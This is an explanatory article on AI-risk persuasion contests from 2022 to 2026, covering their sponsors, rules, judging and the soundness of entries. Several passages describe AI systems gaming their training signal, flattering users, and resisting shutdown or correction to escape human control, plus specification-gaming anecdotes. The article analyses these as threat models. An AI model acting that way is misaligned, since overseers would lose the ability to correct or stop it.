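# Contests for persuasive arguments and public explanations of AI risk

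## What these contests are and why they began

Contests for persuasive arguments and public explanations of AI risk are prize competitions for texts, pictures, films and games that make the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence clear or convincing to people outside the field. The danger is usually AI existential risk, or x-risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nonprofit organisations that worry about this risk have offered such prizes since 2022. The best known, a 2022 competition for very short arguments, drew more than 800 entries and prompted a public dispute about whether anyone should pay for persuasion.

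The sponsors of these contests pay for presentation. When the Center for AI Safety opened its second contest in August 2022, it asked for work that pulled existing ideas together for newcomers and said it was not paying for original research. The following year, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy instead paid for new considerations that might change its own views on AI timelines and AI risk, so the sponsor was also the audience. Its *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* awarded $225,000 to six entries, an average of $37,500 each, compared with $2,000 for a winning explanation at the Center. The difference probably owes more to the two budgets than to any judgement about which work is worth more.

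### The case for AI existential risk

Several large companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people across many kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute named Meta and OpenAI among them in its brief for *Superintelligence Imagined*, a 2024 contest. The most ambitious goal of that effort is superintelligence, which the institute defined as performance beyond even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks.

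Developers train such systems by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, rather than writing out their goals by hand, and a system can score well while pursuing something its developers never intended. If the score comes from customer ratings, the system may learn to flatter customers or fake the ratings. While the system is weak, somebody notices and retrains it. A system that plans better than its overseers might see the correction coming. It would have a reason to prevent it under almost any goal, because it would no longer pursue that goal if someone switched it off or altered it. If it succeeds, people lose control permanently, and they may die as a side effect of whatever the system does next, even if it has no hostility toward them.

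Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Some doubt that AI will become capable enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the complaint that forecasts of this kind overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. Others could accept the capability but doubt that training produces stable goals at all, or expect small failures to teach people how to correct these systems before a large failure comes. People who accept the argument differ over how strong a conclusion it supports. The Future of Life Institute wrote that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if it builds agents more capable than people in every way. The definition of x-risk requires only that such a loss is possible. An argument can show that losing control is possible without showing that it is the default outcome, and a writer can easily slip from one claim to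 the other within a sentence without noticing.

### Who ran the first contests and who paid

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ran both of the 2022 contests that began the series. It works on large-scale risks from AI through technical research, policy advising and public engagement. It looked for entrants on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning whose members have argued about AI risk since its early days. The EA Forum is the main online meeting place of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

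These two forums were convenient places to find writers, but the people best placed to enter were, almost by definition, unlike the people they had to write for. The Center for AI Safety seems to have known this. It considered a work "publicly understandable" if someone could follow it without ever having read either forum or a book or technical paper on AI safety.

The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through a regranting programme that let chosen individuals direct some of its grants. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the Center's second contest was due to end on 31 December. When a reader asked about the contest, an organiser said it was continuing with money from "a different source", but did not name it.

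The Future of Life Institute, which became the main sponsor of such prizes in 2024, works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It was founded in 2014, according to FAD Magazine. Its earlier AI contest, the *Worldbuilding competition*, offered up to $100,000 for plausible, hopeful futures that included strong AI, because the institute considered media portrayals of the future overwhelmingly dystopian. It named the winners in 2022. Two years later it was paying artists to show how superintelligence might threaten humanity, an aim compatible with encouraging hopeful visions of AI.

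### Why the organisers thought the prizes were needed

The Center's organisers aimed the first competition at policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers, whom they thought it essential to convince sooner rather than later. In August the Center for AI Safety explained the reasoning more fully. It said that very few of the technologists, researchers and policymakers who thought about AI were thinking seriously about its existential safety. As a result, the field did not produce as much good research as it might have, and developers might later find it hard to get safety measures adopted. The Center also argued that more public discussion could widen the range of views that respectable people were willing to consider.

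The Center also complained that newcomers who wanted to know why anyone worried about existential risk from AI might have to read whole books or very long series of forum posts. A few strong short introductions existed, but some were out of date and they did not suit every audience. This part of the case was more modest and easier to accept, since a writing prize could plausibly produce the missing introductions.

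The larger hope depends on more steps. Prize money produces texts, which then have to reach people with influence. Those people have to take the risk more seriously and then act differently. A contest pays directly only for the texts.

To show that opinions could change, the Center quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, had been considered "lunatic fringe", and people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. Fewer did so each year, and the Center hoped attitudes toward AI safety would change in the same way. But by the Center's own account, AGI had become respectable because of technological progress and the big laboratories' public relations, and only the public relations resembles what a writing contest can supply.

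By 2024 the complaint had changed. The Future of Life Institute wrote that surveys suggested the public was already concerned about AI, but that public discussion rarely touched on what superintelligence would imply. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and a contest judge, told FAD Magazine that art and other creative approaches were powerful tools for educating people about superintelligence. The institute therefore wanted work that could reach a mass audience, whereas the Center had begun by addressing a few influential professions.

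The public did start paying attention to AI risk, but late and for another reason. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction. The technology columnist Casey Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post announcing the resignation drew 159 million views. Newton wrote that until then the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as fantasy, despite several years of ominous talk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention surged in the days after the post and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies increased it further. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that existential risk had gone mainstream while President Trump resisted a slowdown.

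The earlier contests may still have had an effect. They were aimed first at professionals, and a columnist describing mainstream opinion would not notice if congressional staff or machine-learning researchers had changed their minds. But the immediate cause of the surge was an insider giving up a job, and no contest entry can offer that kind of evidence.

### Explaining, persuading and being right

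Explaining something helps people understand it, while persuading them moves them towards a conclusion. The sentence "A system that learns from customer ratings learns to raise the ratings, whether or not customers are better off" explains how such a system behaves, but a reader can understand it completely and remain unworried. "We test drugs before we sell them, so why not AI?" pushes the reader towards a view about regulation without explaining how AI works.

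The Center's two contests fell roughly on either side of this line. In spring 2022 it asked for paragraphs and one-liners (memorable statements about AI safety of 25 words or fewer) that would be effective with particular audiences. In August it asked for explainers, works that bring together existing research and ideas for readers with no background in them, but it also wanted these to make people take the risk more seriously. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute put one question to all entrants: "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The question calls for an explanation, but its second half assumes there is a threat to explain. A year later, in the rules for Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, the institute listed motivating "action in the real world" among its goals, which goes beyond explaining and persuading.

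Persuasiveness is how far a message moves its audience towards a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. "Every species that met a smarter one died out, and we are about to meet a smarter one" is somewhat persuasive but unsound, since rats, dogs and pigeons have done very well alongside humans. Another argument is that engineers sometimes miss faults before release, and a fault in a very capable and widely used system could do great harm, so releasing such a system carries some risk of great harm. This is about as likely to be sound as any argument on the subject, but few listeners would remember it for long.

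Judging soundness is harder here than in most debates because the crucial premises concern systems that nobody has built yet. No one can look up, for example, whether a superintelligent system would resist correction. A judge can still check the facts, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the writer's confidence fits the evidence.

Short formats make even that difficult. In its 2024 brief, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of superintelligence ("a system of this kind") by 2027. It added in a note that the prediction was actually for "high-level machine intelligence", a related idea with its own definition. The two may be close enough that the substitution does little harm, but readers need the note to judge that, and a 25-word entry has no room for it.

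### The contests from 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main prizes for communicating AI risk to outsiders. The last differs slightly from the others because the Canadian Journalism Foundation (CJF) gives it for reporting on a national media platform. It is named for Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer and Nobel laureate, and the AI Safety Foundation supports it. The catastrophic risks the CJF has in mind include uncontrollable AI, by which it means systems that acquire power to pursue their own goals.

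| Contest | Organiser | Year | Format asked for | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | Center for AI Safety | 2022 | One-liners and paragraphs | $20,000 in total |
| Bounty for explainers | Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Explainers, in writing or other media | $20,000, as up to ten awards of $2,000 |
| Superintelligence Imagined | Future of Life Institute | 2024 | Any medium, hosted online | $70,000, raised from $50,000 |
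| Keep The Future Human Creative Contest | Keep The Future Human, a Future of Life Institute project | 2025 | Digital media about one essay | Over $100,000 on offer |
| Hinton Award for Excellence in AI Safety Reporting | CJF | 2026 deadline | Canadian journalism | $10,000 |

The 2025 contest was based on Aguirre's own essay. *Keep The Future Human* argues for halting the development of AGI and superintelligence before people lose control of them, so entrants had a specific policy position to work from as well as a risk to describe.

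Two prizes that took entries in the autumn of 2026 are easy to confuse with these contests. Existential Hope offered $10,000 for a meme, short video or other brief work about a realistic, hopeful future, with "optimism & accuracy" as a single judging criterion. This is nearly the opposite of the risk contests, but it raises the same question of what happens when the two halves of the criterion conflict. GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, a $100,000 contest for stories and essays, required entrants to imagine that frontier AI progress stopped on 1 September 2026. Its premise that AI would keep getting faster and cheaper but never become superhuman excludes the main subject of the risk contests.

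Safety groups have meanwhile directly approached people who already have an audience. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the groups were contacting science educators and creators who post about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry. That month Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered the launch of Team Human in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #83*, describing it as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman* page, the creators who lead it have more than 300 million subscribers between them. The Center promised to deliver the movement's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

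Team Human is a petition and offers no prize. Contest organisers, however, had also begun to give more weight to reach. In 2025 the organisers of the Keep The Future Human contest judged each entry partly on its plan for finding an audience, and offered grants of $500 or more to help promote prize-winning work.

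## The 2022 competition for short arguments

The AI Safety Arguments Competition opened in late April 2022 and took entries until 27 May. Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, posted the announcement, with Sidney Hough as a co-author. Another organiser, who worked for Hendrycks and posted as ThomasW, later answered entrants' questions about the judging.

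### The call for entries

The organisers offered $20,000 in total and expected to split it among roughly 20 to 40 entries. They wanted short material for outreach to policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. In the organisers' view, policymakers might not know the latest advances or have the background to follow them, and would care more about the consequences for society and which policies help. Technology executives would know the latest systems but not how they work inside, and would read with funding and hiring decisions in mind. Machine-learning researchers would know the field well and might already have heard about x-risk without doing anything about it. Each entry had to suit at least one of these audiences, and the organisers doubted that many could suit all three.

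An entry could be a one-liner of up to 25 words or a paragraph of any length. One-liners did not have to be full sentences, and slogans were welcome. The organisers gave three samples, which they called unrefined. One was an 11-word warning that building machines smarter than people is playing with fire. Another repeated Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. The longest, at 22 words, used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that people control the fate of gorillas because people are smarter. Since two of the three samples borrowed someone else's words or idea, entrants could infer that originality was not the main concern.

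The organisers suggested that paragraphs could cover dangers such as weaponised AI, badly specified objectives, systems that seek power, and "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent. Entrants could also discuss the ethics of existential risk, answer common misconceptions, or build a paragraph around an analogy or quotation. The organisers linked to a collection of existing paragraphs and asked entrants to write better ones.

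The organizers did not want arguments for specific technical approaches to safety. They also offered no prize for arguments that the risk is small, and some readers objected to this one-sidedness in the comments. Another reader asked whether "AI safety" meant only technical research or also covered governance, which was a fair question because the contest listed policymakers first among its audiences.

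Entrants posted their work as comments under the announcement or sent it through a form. They had to name the original source if the text was not their own, give a source for any factual claim, and state the intended audience. Each comment was supposed to contain one entry. People could enter as often as they liked, and the organisers noted that someone with several great entries might win a good fraction of the money.

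The organisers also made several promises about what would happen after the deadline:

- They would test the arguments with each of the three audiences and collect feedback.
- They would compile the top entries into a public repository for people working on x-risk.
- They expected to combine the best paragraphs and one-liners into executive summaries.
- After some experimentation with the audiences, they would use the arguments in various outreach projects.
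- They would open a second competition, for longer work, in about a month.

The audience tests were the most ambitious item. In an audience test, members of the intended audience see a message, and someone measures how they react or whether their opinions change. Without one, a judge who calls an argument effective is predicting how other people will respond to it.

### What the rules encouraged

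Most entries were public, so anyone could read them while the competition was still running. The organisers invited people to adapt each other's work in replies, and said they would pay for an adaptation according to how significant and new it was. If two entries were extremely similar, the credit would normally go to whoever had posted first.

The rule on similar entries encourages entrants to post an idea early, before somebody else does, while the rule on adaptations encourages them to wait and improve the best of what others have posted. An entrant with a good idea could submit it through the form, where rivals would not see it, but then nobody could improve it either. The prizes were small enough that few entrants are likely to have weighed these options carefully.

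The open thread produced the kind of borrowing the organisers hoped for. One entrant posted a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms for something else. An adaptation replaced the AI with property developers and the people with an ant colony. Its writer vaguely remembered seeing the ant comparison elsewhere, another commenter suggested Elon Musk, and a reply confirmed this and supplied Musk's wording. Commenters had improved a line and traced its source within a few comments, which they could not have done in a closed contest. Yudkowsky's line also appeared again as a separate entry, so the organisers needed their rule about duplicates.

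Public entry also let critics challenge a misleading argument before it won anything. Hough said the organisers would vet entries as they came in, and encouraged anyone with concerns about an entry to raise them with its author or the organisers. But this relied on critics being willing to check entries unpaid, for a contest that some of them disliked.

Entrants could submit borrowed text if they credited it, and the organisers said they might reward both the original author and the person who found the passage. Paying people to search makes sense as a way to get good arguments with little effort, because someone who has read widely may find a better paragraph in ten minutes than they could write in a day. It makes less sense for lines that everybody on the forums already knew. The organisers wrote of rewarding the person who brought a passage "to our attention", but they very likely already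 knew Yudkowsky's line.

The Center for AI Safety later said that many of the entries came from existing work. One of the winners included Shane Legg's remark about people rolling their eyes at AGI, which the Center then quoted when it announced the results. An entry that used this remark placed it after a 1966 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The entrant offered a long and a short version, and about three-quarters of the words in the short one were Good's or Legg's. The entrant chose the two quotations and linked them, which was still useful because Good's passage alone could sound like old science fiction and Legg's remark alone gives no reason to worry.

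The rule about giving credit was harder to follow than it seemed. Several entrants admitted that they had probably taken a line from a source they could not remember, or that they had looked for the original without finding it. Judges could do little with these honest admissions.

Third, the rules encouraged people to submit many entries. Suppose an entrant has three hours. They could spend all of it on one careful paragraph with a 40% chance of winning, or write a dozen one-liners in 15 minutes each, every one with a 10% chance. The paragraph would win 0.4 prizes on average, and the one-liners would win 1.2. The paragraph would be the better use of the time only if its prize were more than three times as large as the prize for a one-liner. The judges were free to award prizes that way, but the entrant could not know in advance whether they would.

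Some entrants seem to have reasoned this way. One submitted two nearly identical versions of a short paragraph, comparing AI with corporations in one and with governments in the other. That could also be sensible tailoring, because officials and executives may not respond well to the same comparison. Other entries were off topic. One advised mid-career people interested in effective altruism to get careers coaching, and did not mention AI.

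Many small prizes have advantages over one large one. The organisers needed arguments about different dangers for different audiences, which a single winning entry could not have provided. A contest that is easy to enter also attracts people who would never write a long essay for an uncertain reward, but someone has to read all the entries.

### Judging the entries

The organisers said they would award the money according to "effectiveness and epistemic soundness as judged by us", and that "arguments must not be misleading". They did not define epistemic soundness, which is presumably close to soundness in the sense used above, or say how they would judge an entry that did well on one standard and only fairly well on the other.

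If the judges add a score for soundness to a score for effectiveness, being very memorable can make up for a weak step in an argument's reasoning. If they treat soundness as a minimum requirement, a weak enough step disqualifies the argument, but entrants who have met the requirement earn nothing extra for being more careful. Hough described the second arrangement in a reply to a critic, saying that the organisers wanted "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". On that reading, the prizes go to the most effective of the sound arguments. This is a reasonable way to run a contest for outreach material, provided that the minimum is high and somebody enforces it.

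The competition received more than 800 entries. The LessWrong thread has 518 comments, including questions, replies and complaints, so many of the entries probably came through the EA Forum or the form. However, some people broke the rules by putting several entries in one comment.

The Center for AI Safety announced the results on 4 August, nearly ten weeks after the deadline, in *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, which also launched the bounty for explainers. The Center described the selection in one sentence, saying that it had relied on "an effort by 29 volunteers" and that its staff had then reviewed the entries by hand and checked the facts. If the 800 entries were divided equally, each volunteer would read about 28 with one reader per entry, or 83 with three. Either number is manageable over a few weeks, particularly when many of the entries are a sentence long.

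The staff checked only entries that the volunteers had already chosen. If the volunteers chose partly by how striking an entry was, the staff received entries that were more striking than the rest but perhaps no more accurate, and they might never have seen careful but dull ones. This selection effect could have been small or even favourable if the volunteers also rejected bad reasoning.

Fact-checking also covers only part of soundness. A checker can confirm that Putin said what an entrant claims he said, or that a survey found a certain percentage. The gorilla sample contains hardly anything to look up, because everyone agrees about the gorillas. A reader might dispute whether people's relation to gorillas is a good guide to AI's relation to people, but a source cannot settle that. The organisers asked everyone who made a factual claim for sources, which must have made fact-checking much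 faster.

During the judging, someone suggested that the winners would depend on who wrote the entries rather than on what they said. ThomasW replied that the judges had not looked at entrants' names or at the number of upvotes (forum members' votes in favor of a comment). He added that people with high standing on the forums might still do well if they were better writers.

Ignoring upvotes was the right decision for this contest. The voters were forum members, most of whom had long accepted the importance of AI safety, so their approval is poor evidence of what would persuade a sceptical official. It might have been better evidence of whether an argument was sound, since regular readers of these forums are quick to notice a bad argument, though they may be slower when it supports something they believe.

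The judges did take account of famous names inside an entry. ThomasW gave the examples of Stuart Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and explained that quoting Hawking "can add some ethos to the outside world", meaning that his reputation makes the words more credible. This is probably correct about audiences, but the two names differ in their value as evidence. Russell is an expert on AI, so his worry is some evidence about the risk, while Hawking's expertise was in physics, so his name adds more to an entry's persuasiveness than to its soundness. Under a rule that counts both, a line borrowed from a celebrity has an advantage over an equally good line by an unknown entrant.

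ThomasW also turned away work that came in late and suggested the second competition instead.

### The results

The Center released about 80 entries, roughly the top tenth, in a spreadsheet and said it would divide the prize money among them "in varying proportions". If the whole $20,000 went to these entries, the average prize was $250. It would have been between $500 and $1,000 with the 20 to 40 winners that the organisers had first expected. Averaged over all 800 entries, the pool comes to $25 each, a fair estimate of an entry's expected winnings before judging. Individual winners may have received more or less than $250, because the shares varied and a person with several winning entries would have collected several shares.

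The organisers did not explain why they had at least twice as many winners as planned. They had received a lot of material, and a longer list suited what they now said they wanted. At the launch they had described the entries as content for outreach, but in August the Center for AI Safety said the main intention had been to collect "points to riff on in other work". A speaker or writer can develop a good idea even if it is clumsily worded, so the standard for inclusion can be lower than for a line meant to persuade a minister without further editing.

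The spreadsheet was modeled on a list of examples of specification gaming kept by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher. In specification gaming, a system follows the literal wording of its instructions but not their purpose. People look through a list like Krakovna's for a case that fits, and the order matters little to them. The Center's list was in random order, and one reader wished that the best talking points came first, or at least that the Center had sorted them into categories.

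ThomasW gave two reasons for not ranking the arguments. The organisers did not feel they had enough data to rank the top 80 or so accurately, although some were certainly better than others. ThomasW also doubted that an objective order existed, because the best argument depends on the audience and on the point the speaker wants to make.

The shortage of data is plausible. If readers scored each entry out of ten and their scores typically differed from its true average by about 2 points, the typical error in the gap between two entries' averages would be 2 × √(2/n), where n is the number of readers per entry. With three readers per entry, this is about 1.6 points, probably more than the real difference between most pairs of entries in the top tenth. To reduce this to half a point, the Center would have needed 32 readers per entry, but it had only 29 volunteers. A ranking based on a few scores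 per entry would have mostly reflected which volunteers read which entries.

However, the same uncertainty applies at the bottom of the list. If the Center could not reliably separate the 20th entry from the 60th, it could not reliably separate the 80th from the 81st, which won nothing. Any contest with a cut-off has this problem, and the staff's own review may have reduced it, but a place on the list is still weak evidence that an argument was better than the ones just below it. The varying shares are also a little awkward for the Center, because the judges must have had some way to decide that one entry deserved more than another. Grading the entries roughly into two or three levels would have been enough to set the shares, and would have helped readers.

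ThomasW's other reason rules out a single ranking, but the organisers had named three audiences at the start and could have produced a ranking for each. They would have needed people from those audiences to do the scoring, or at least judges who knew them well. ThomasW said that the organisers had also tried sorting the points into categories but had not found this useful, because there were so many points and many fell into more than one category. The overlap was perhaps not a very good reason to give up, since a spreadsheet can carry several labels in each row and the entrants had already stated whom they were writing for.

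The winners also had to accept that their entries would enter the public domain, where anyone can copy, change or sell a text without asking or naming its author. This is convenient for a speechwriter who wants to use a line, but an entrant who submits a quotation from a living author cannot give away that author's rights. The problem hardly matters in practice for a sentence or two, though it might for a long paragraph from a recent book. In the explainer bounty it announced alongside the results, the Center instead took a non-exclusive licence from the winners, and entrants had to confirm that the work was original and that they owned the copyright.

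The Center for AI Safety published the list with a warning that public outreach can do harm and that people who do it should know their audience. It asked anyone thinking of using the arguments with the public to consider contacting it first, but could not require this because the text was free for anyone to use.

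## What the short arguments said and whether they hold up

Most of the entries that the Center for AI Safety hoped people would adapt rely on a few devices. An entrant compares AI with something familiar, recalls a failed forecast, cites experts, tells a story about a program that cheated, asks a question the listener has to answer, or replies to a common objection. The table gives an example of each, whether or not it won, and the most important premise its writer left out. In the text of its announcement, the Center identified only one passage as part of a winning entry, Shane Legg's remark about people rolling their eyes at AGI.

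| Type | Specimen | Premise left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | "Imagine playing your first ever chess game against a grandmaster." | People and AI will be opponents, and skill alone will decide who wins |
| Failed forecast | "Airplanes were fighting each other eleven years later." | Doubts about AI are like the old doubts about flight |
| Appeal to experts | "It's time to listen to AI experts, not AI pundits." | The experts agree, and their expertise extends to systems nobody has built |
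| Anecdote of cheating | "As long as the game didn't continue, it could never lose." | A powerful system will do in the world what a weak one did in a game |
| Burden-shifting question | "Why would a computer that is smarter than us need us?" | A system will spare people only if it needs them |
| Answer to an objection | "Why can't you just shut off bitcoin?" | A dangerous AI would run in many places and have human defenders |

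### Analogies

Entrants compared people facing advanced AI with ants, apes, turtles, cockroaches and cats. One entrant asked how long a group of preschoolers could keep an adult locked up, and guessed less than a couple of hours.

These comparisons all make the serious point that a large gap in intelligence can decide who controls whom, but most of them also involve some other advantage. An adult is much bigger and stronger than a preschooler and could probably walk out without a plan. A grandmaster beats a beginner when both start with the same pieces, but would struggle with only a king and pawns. In a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. The chess comparison doesn't show how quickly a very skilled system could make up for a poor starting position, and much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over that question.

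The comparison with builders and an anthill explains motive better, because it shows how a system could destroy people without hating them. Its weakness is that people design AI systems, while the ants had no part in designing the builders. Someone who thinks training gives developers a good deal of control over a system's goals can accept the comparison and remain unworried.

One entrant fixed this by having the ants invent humans. The ants program them to make lots of food and, as a precaution, forbid them to use anteaters. The humans start a farm, water the crops and flood the colony. This version has designers, an instruction, a safety measure and a reason the measure fails, but it takes well over 100 words. A sceptic could still reply that humans clever enough to farm would know the ants did not want to drown, in which case the argument depends on whether the humans would care.

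The analogies are also hard to combine. The entry about the grandmaster described a "malicious" AGI, while the anthill comparison depends on AI being able to do harm without malice. A speaker who used both would leave the audience unsure what to worry about. Similarly, several entrants warned that a very intelligent system would be unpredictable, while others confidently predicted that it would resist being turned off. These claims are compatible, since a beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. However, a list of separate one-liners has no room for that explanation.

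### Forecasts and experts

The line about fighting airplanes followed a reminder that people had once expected flight to take a million years. Such examples are easy to find because people remember those who doubted a technology that later worked. But forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

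The history supports the fairly modest conclusion that confident people can be badly wrong about when a technology will arrive. This is a good answer to someone who is certain that nothing will happen, but it cannot make an alarming forecast likely, because it counts equally against anyone who is certain of a catastrophe. The entries also conflict with each other, since according to one, everyone who had tried to predict the pace of AI had been wrong, and according to another, those who predicted accelerating progress "were always right".

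Expert opinion is better evidence, if the experts said what the entrant claims and know the subject. One entrant cited Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and applied it to Stuart Russell while admitting that he was only 60. Even if the rule is reliable, it shows only that superintelligence is possible, and people who accept that still disagree about whether it would be dangerous. Another entrant quoted the same rule and then moved from what scientists call possible to what they call probable, which the rule does not cover.

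Some claims about expert opinion were poorly supported. One entrant gave the experts' average estimate of human extinction from unaligned AGI this century as "10-20% (?)". Another wrote that most AI experts thought AI much likelier than climate change to wipe out human life. When a reader doubted this, the entrant traced it to an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper and found that it linked to a paper summarising various risks, with no obvious source for the word "most". Piper's sentence also appears in the thread as a one-liner for policymakers, so a speaker could easily repeat the claim without having seen the correction.

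### Anecdotes, questions and replies

Stories about programs that cheat (specification gaming) have an advantage over analogies because they describe things AI systems have done. But in most of these stories, people noticed the loophole, laughed at it and could have closed it. The stories are alarming only with the added assumption that people will miss the loopholes a more capable system finds, or notice them too late.

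A burden-shifting question leaves the listener to supply the argument. People look after many things they don't need, including old dogs, ruined abbeys and whales, so the question in the table is easier to answer than it sounds. An AI system might have no such preferences, but the entrant would have to argue for that.

Another entrant cited crowd forecasts of around a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and around a 2.5% chance of extinction caused by AI, then asked whether the reader would take a random pill from a pile of 100 if 5 were poison. This was one of the more careful entries, because it gave probabilities and pointed out that people can worry about AI without thinking disaster is likely. However, a fatal pill is more like extinction than a catastrophe that most people might survive, so the pile should contain two or three poisoned pills. The entry also offers no reward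 for taking a pill, whereas people build AI because they expect to gain from it. A rival entry about Russian roulette handled this better by offering the player a chance of winning lottery numbers.

Replies to objections were often the soundest entries, mainly because their claims were the most limited. One entrant wrote that AI's appearance in fiction makes it neither more nor less likely in reality. Another wrote that the worry isn't wrong just because technology billionaires share it. Both points are correct, but they only rebut bad reasons for dismissing the risk and don't give a reason to believe in it.

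The reply about Bitcoin is more ambitious, and it is stronger now than in 2022, when the most capable models ran mainly in data centres that their owners could shut down. Developers have since released much more capable models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall all the copies. Many people would also object to losing a system they rely on. But the comparison does not show that a downloaded model would do anything dangerous.

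### Rebuilding an argument from eight words

One entrant submitted a line by Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." It uses less than a third of the 25 words allowed and is one of the cleverest entries, because it makes a robot's interest in survival follow from an errand. The full argument for x-risk behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will build a system that chooses the actions it expects to achieve its goal best.
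2. The system is much less likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off first.
3. The system will understand that somebody might do so.
4. It will have some way of preventing this that costs its goal less than the risk of a shutdown does.
5. It will have no other aim, such as deferring to people, that outweighs the advantage.
6. So it will try to prevent people from switching it off.
7. It will succeed, because it is capable enough and people do not notice or correct the problem in time.
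8. Its goal will conflict with something that people need, and people will never regain the ability to stop it.
9. So people will permanently lose control, and may die.

Russell's sentence states the second premise. By using coffee as his example, he also suggests that the problem does not require an evil or ambitious goal, and an attentive reader can reason most of the way to the sixth step. The sentence does not support the seventh or eighth premise, so a reader could accept it completely and still imagine a robot that tries to avoid being switched off and fails.

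The fourth premise is less obvious than it seems. Suppose the robot has a chance *p* of getting the coffee if nobody interferes, and a chance *q* that somebody switches it off first. If it doesn't resist, it succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. If it can prevent a shutdown completely, but doing so lowers its chance of success by *c* in other ways, it succeeds with probability *p* − *c*. Resisting therefore improves its chance of success only when *qp* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 2%, *c* has to be less than 1.8 percentage points.

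A weak robot that fought its owner would probably lose much more than that, while a system that could quietly copy itself to another computer might lose almost nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger for very capable systems than for the coffee-fetching robot that makes the line memorable.

Russell himself challenges the fifth premise by proposing systems that are uncertain about what people want. Such a system has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike. This may not work once the system becomes confident that it understands people better than they understand themselves. Either way, an audience that hears the line alone may think it must be true of all AI, when it is a warning about one way of designing it.

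The number of premises also matters. If a listener doubts only the first, fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth premises, and gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the chance that all the premises are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That would be frightening, but well below the near-certainty that the coffee line conveys. Disaster could also happen in other ways, so the listener's total estimate might be higher.

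A one-liner can state one of these steps accurately, as in "A system that plans towards almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, unless its designers remove that reason." This 23-word sentence includes the condition that the coffee line leaves out, but it is much duller and still doesn't cover whether the system would succeed.

### Six entries checked

One entrant told policymakers about an AI that mastered Tetris, played until the game became impossibly fast, and paused just before the last piece would have ended the game. Tom Murphy had written the program nine years earlier. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presented a simple, general method for automating Nintendo Entertainment System games. The program was real, although the paper is dated 1 April and lists "pit-jumping" among its keywords.

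In the summary of a conference talk, Murphy explained that one program analyzes a person's play and works out what counts as winning by finding numbers in the console's memory that go up as the game goes well. A second program then searches for button presses that increase those numbers. Murphy called some of the results impressive and others "hilariously bad". Tetris was one of the bad ones. The program played it terribly, and pausing was the best option left when every other button led to defeat.

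The program did pause the game, but it had not mastered Tetris. FlowingData's *Computer program learns to play classic Nintendo games* (2015) also noted that it found and used glitches, so its habit of exploiting games was real. An accurate version fits into 25 words: "A program built to push up a game's numbers was bad at Tetris. Just before losing, it paused the game and never unpaused it." The correction changes the lesson slightly. The entrant described a system that became very skilled and then cheated, but the real program cheated because it had no skill, so the example is poor evidence that cheating grows with ability.

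The entry about the flight forecast is accurate but misleading. *The New York Times* published the forecast in an editorial on 9 October 1903, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December, so the entrant's "less than 10 weeks" is correct. However, the editorial was making fun of Samuel Langley, whose flying machine had fallen into the Potomac two days earlier. Its range of one to ten million years came from a mocking comparison with the evolution of birds, not from an engineer's calculation. A fairer version would say that a *New York Times* editorial mocked flying machines in October 1903, that the Wrights flew that December, and that mockery is poor evidence.

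Ernest Rutherford's remark is also true but misleading. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". According to the report in *The Times* of London, he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he was right about those, because on average they used more energy than they released. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report and soon thought of a different method, a neutron chain reaction, which later made both reactors and bombs possible.

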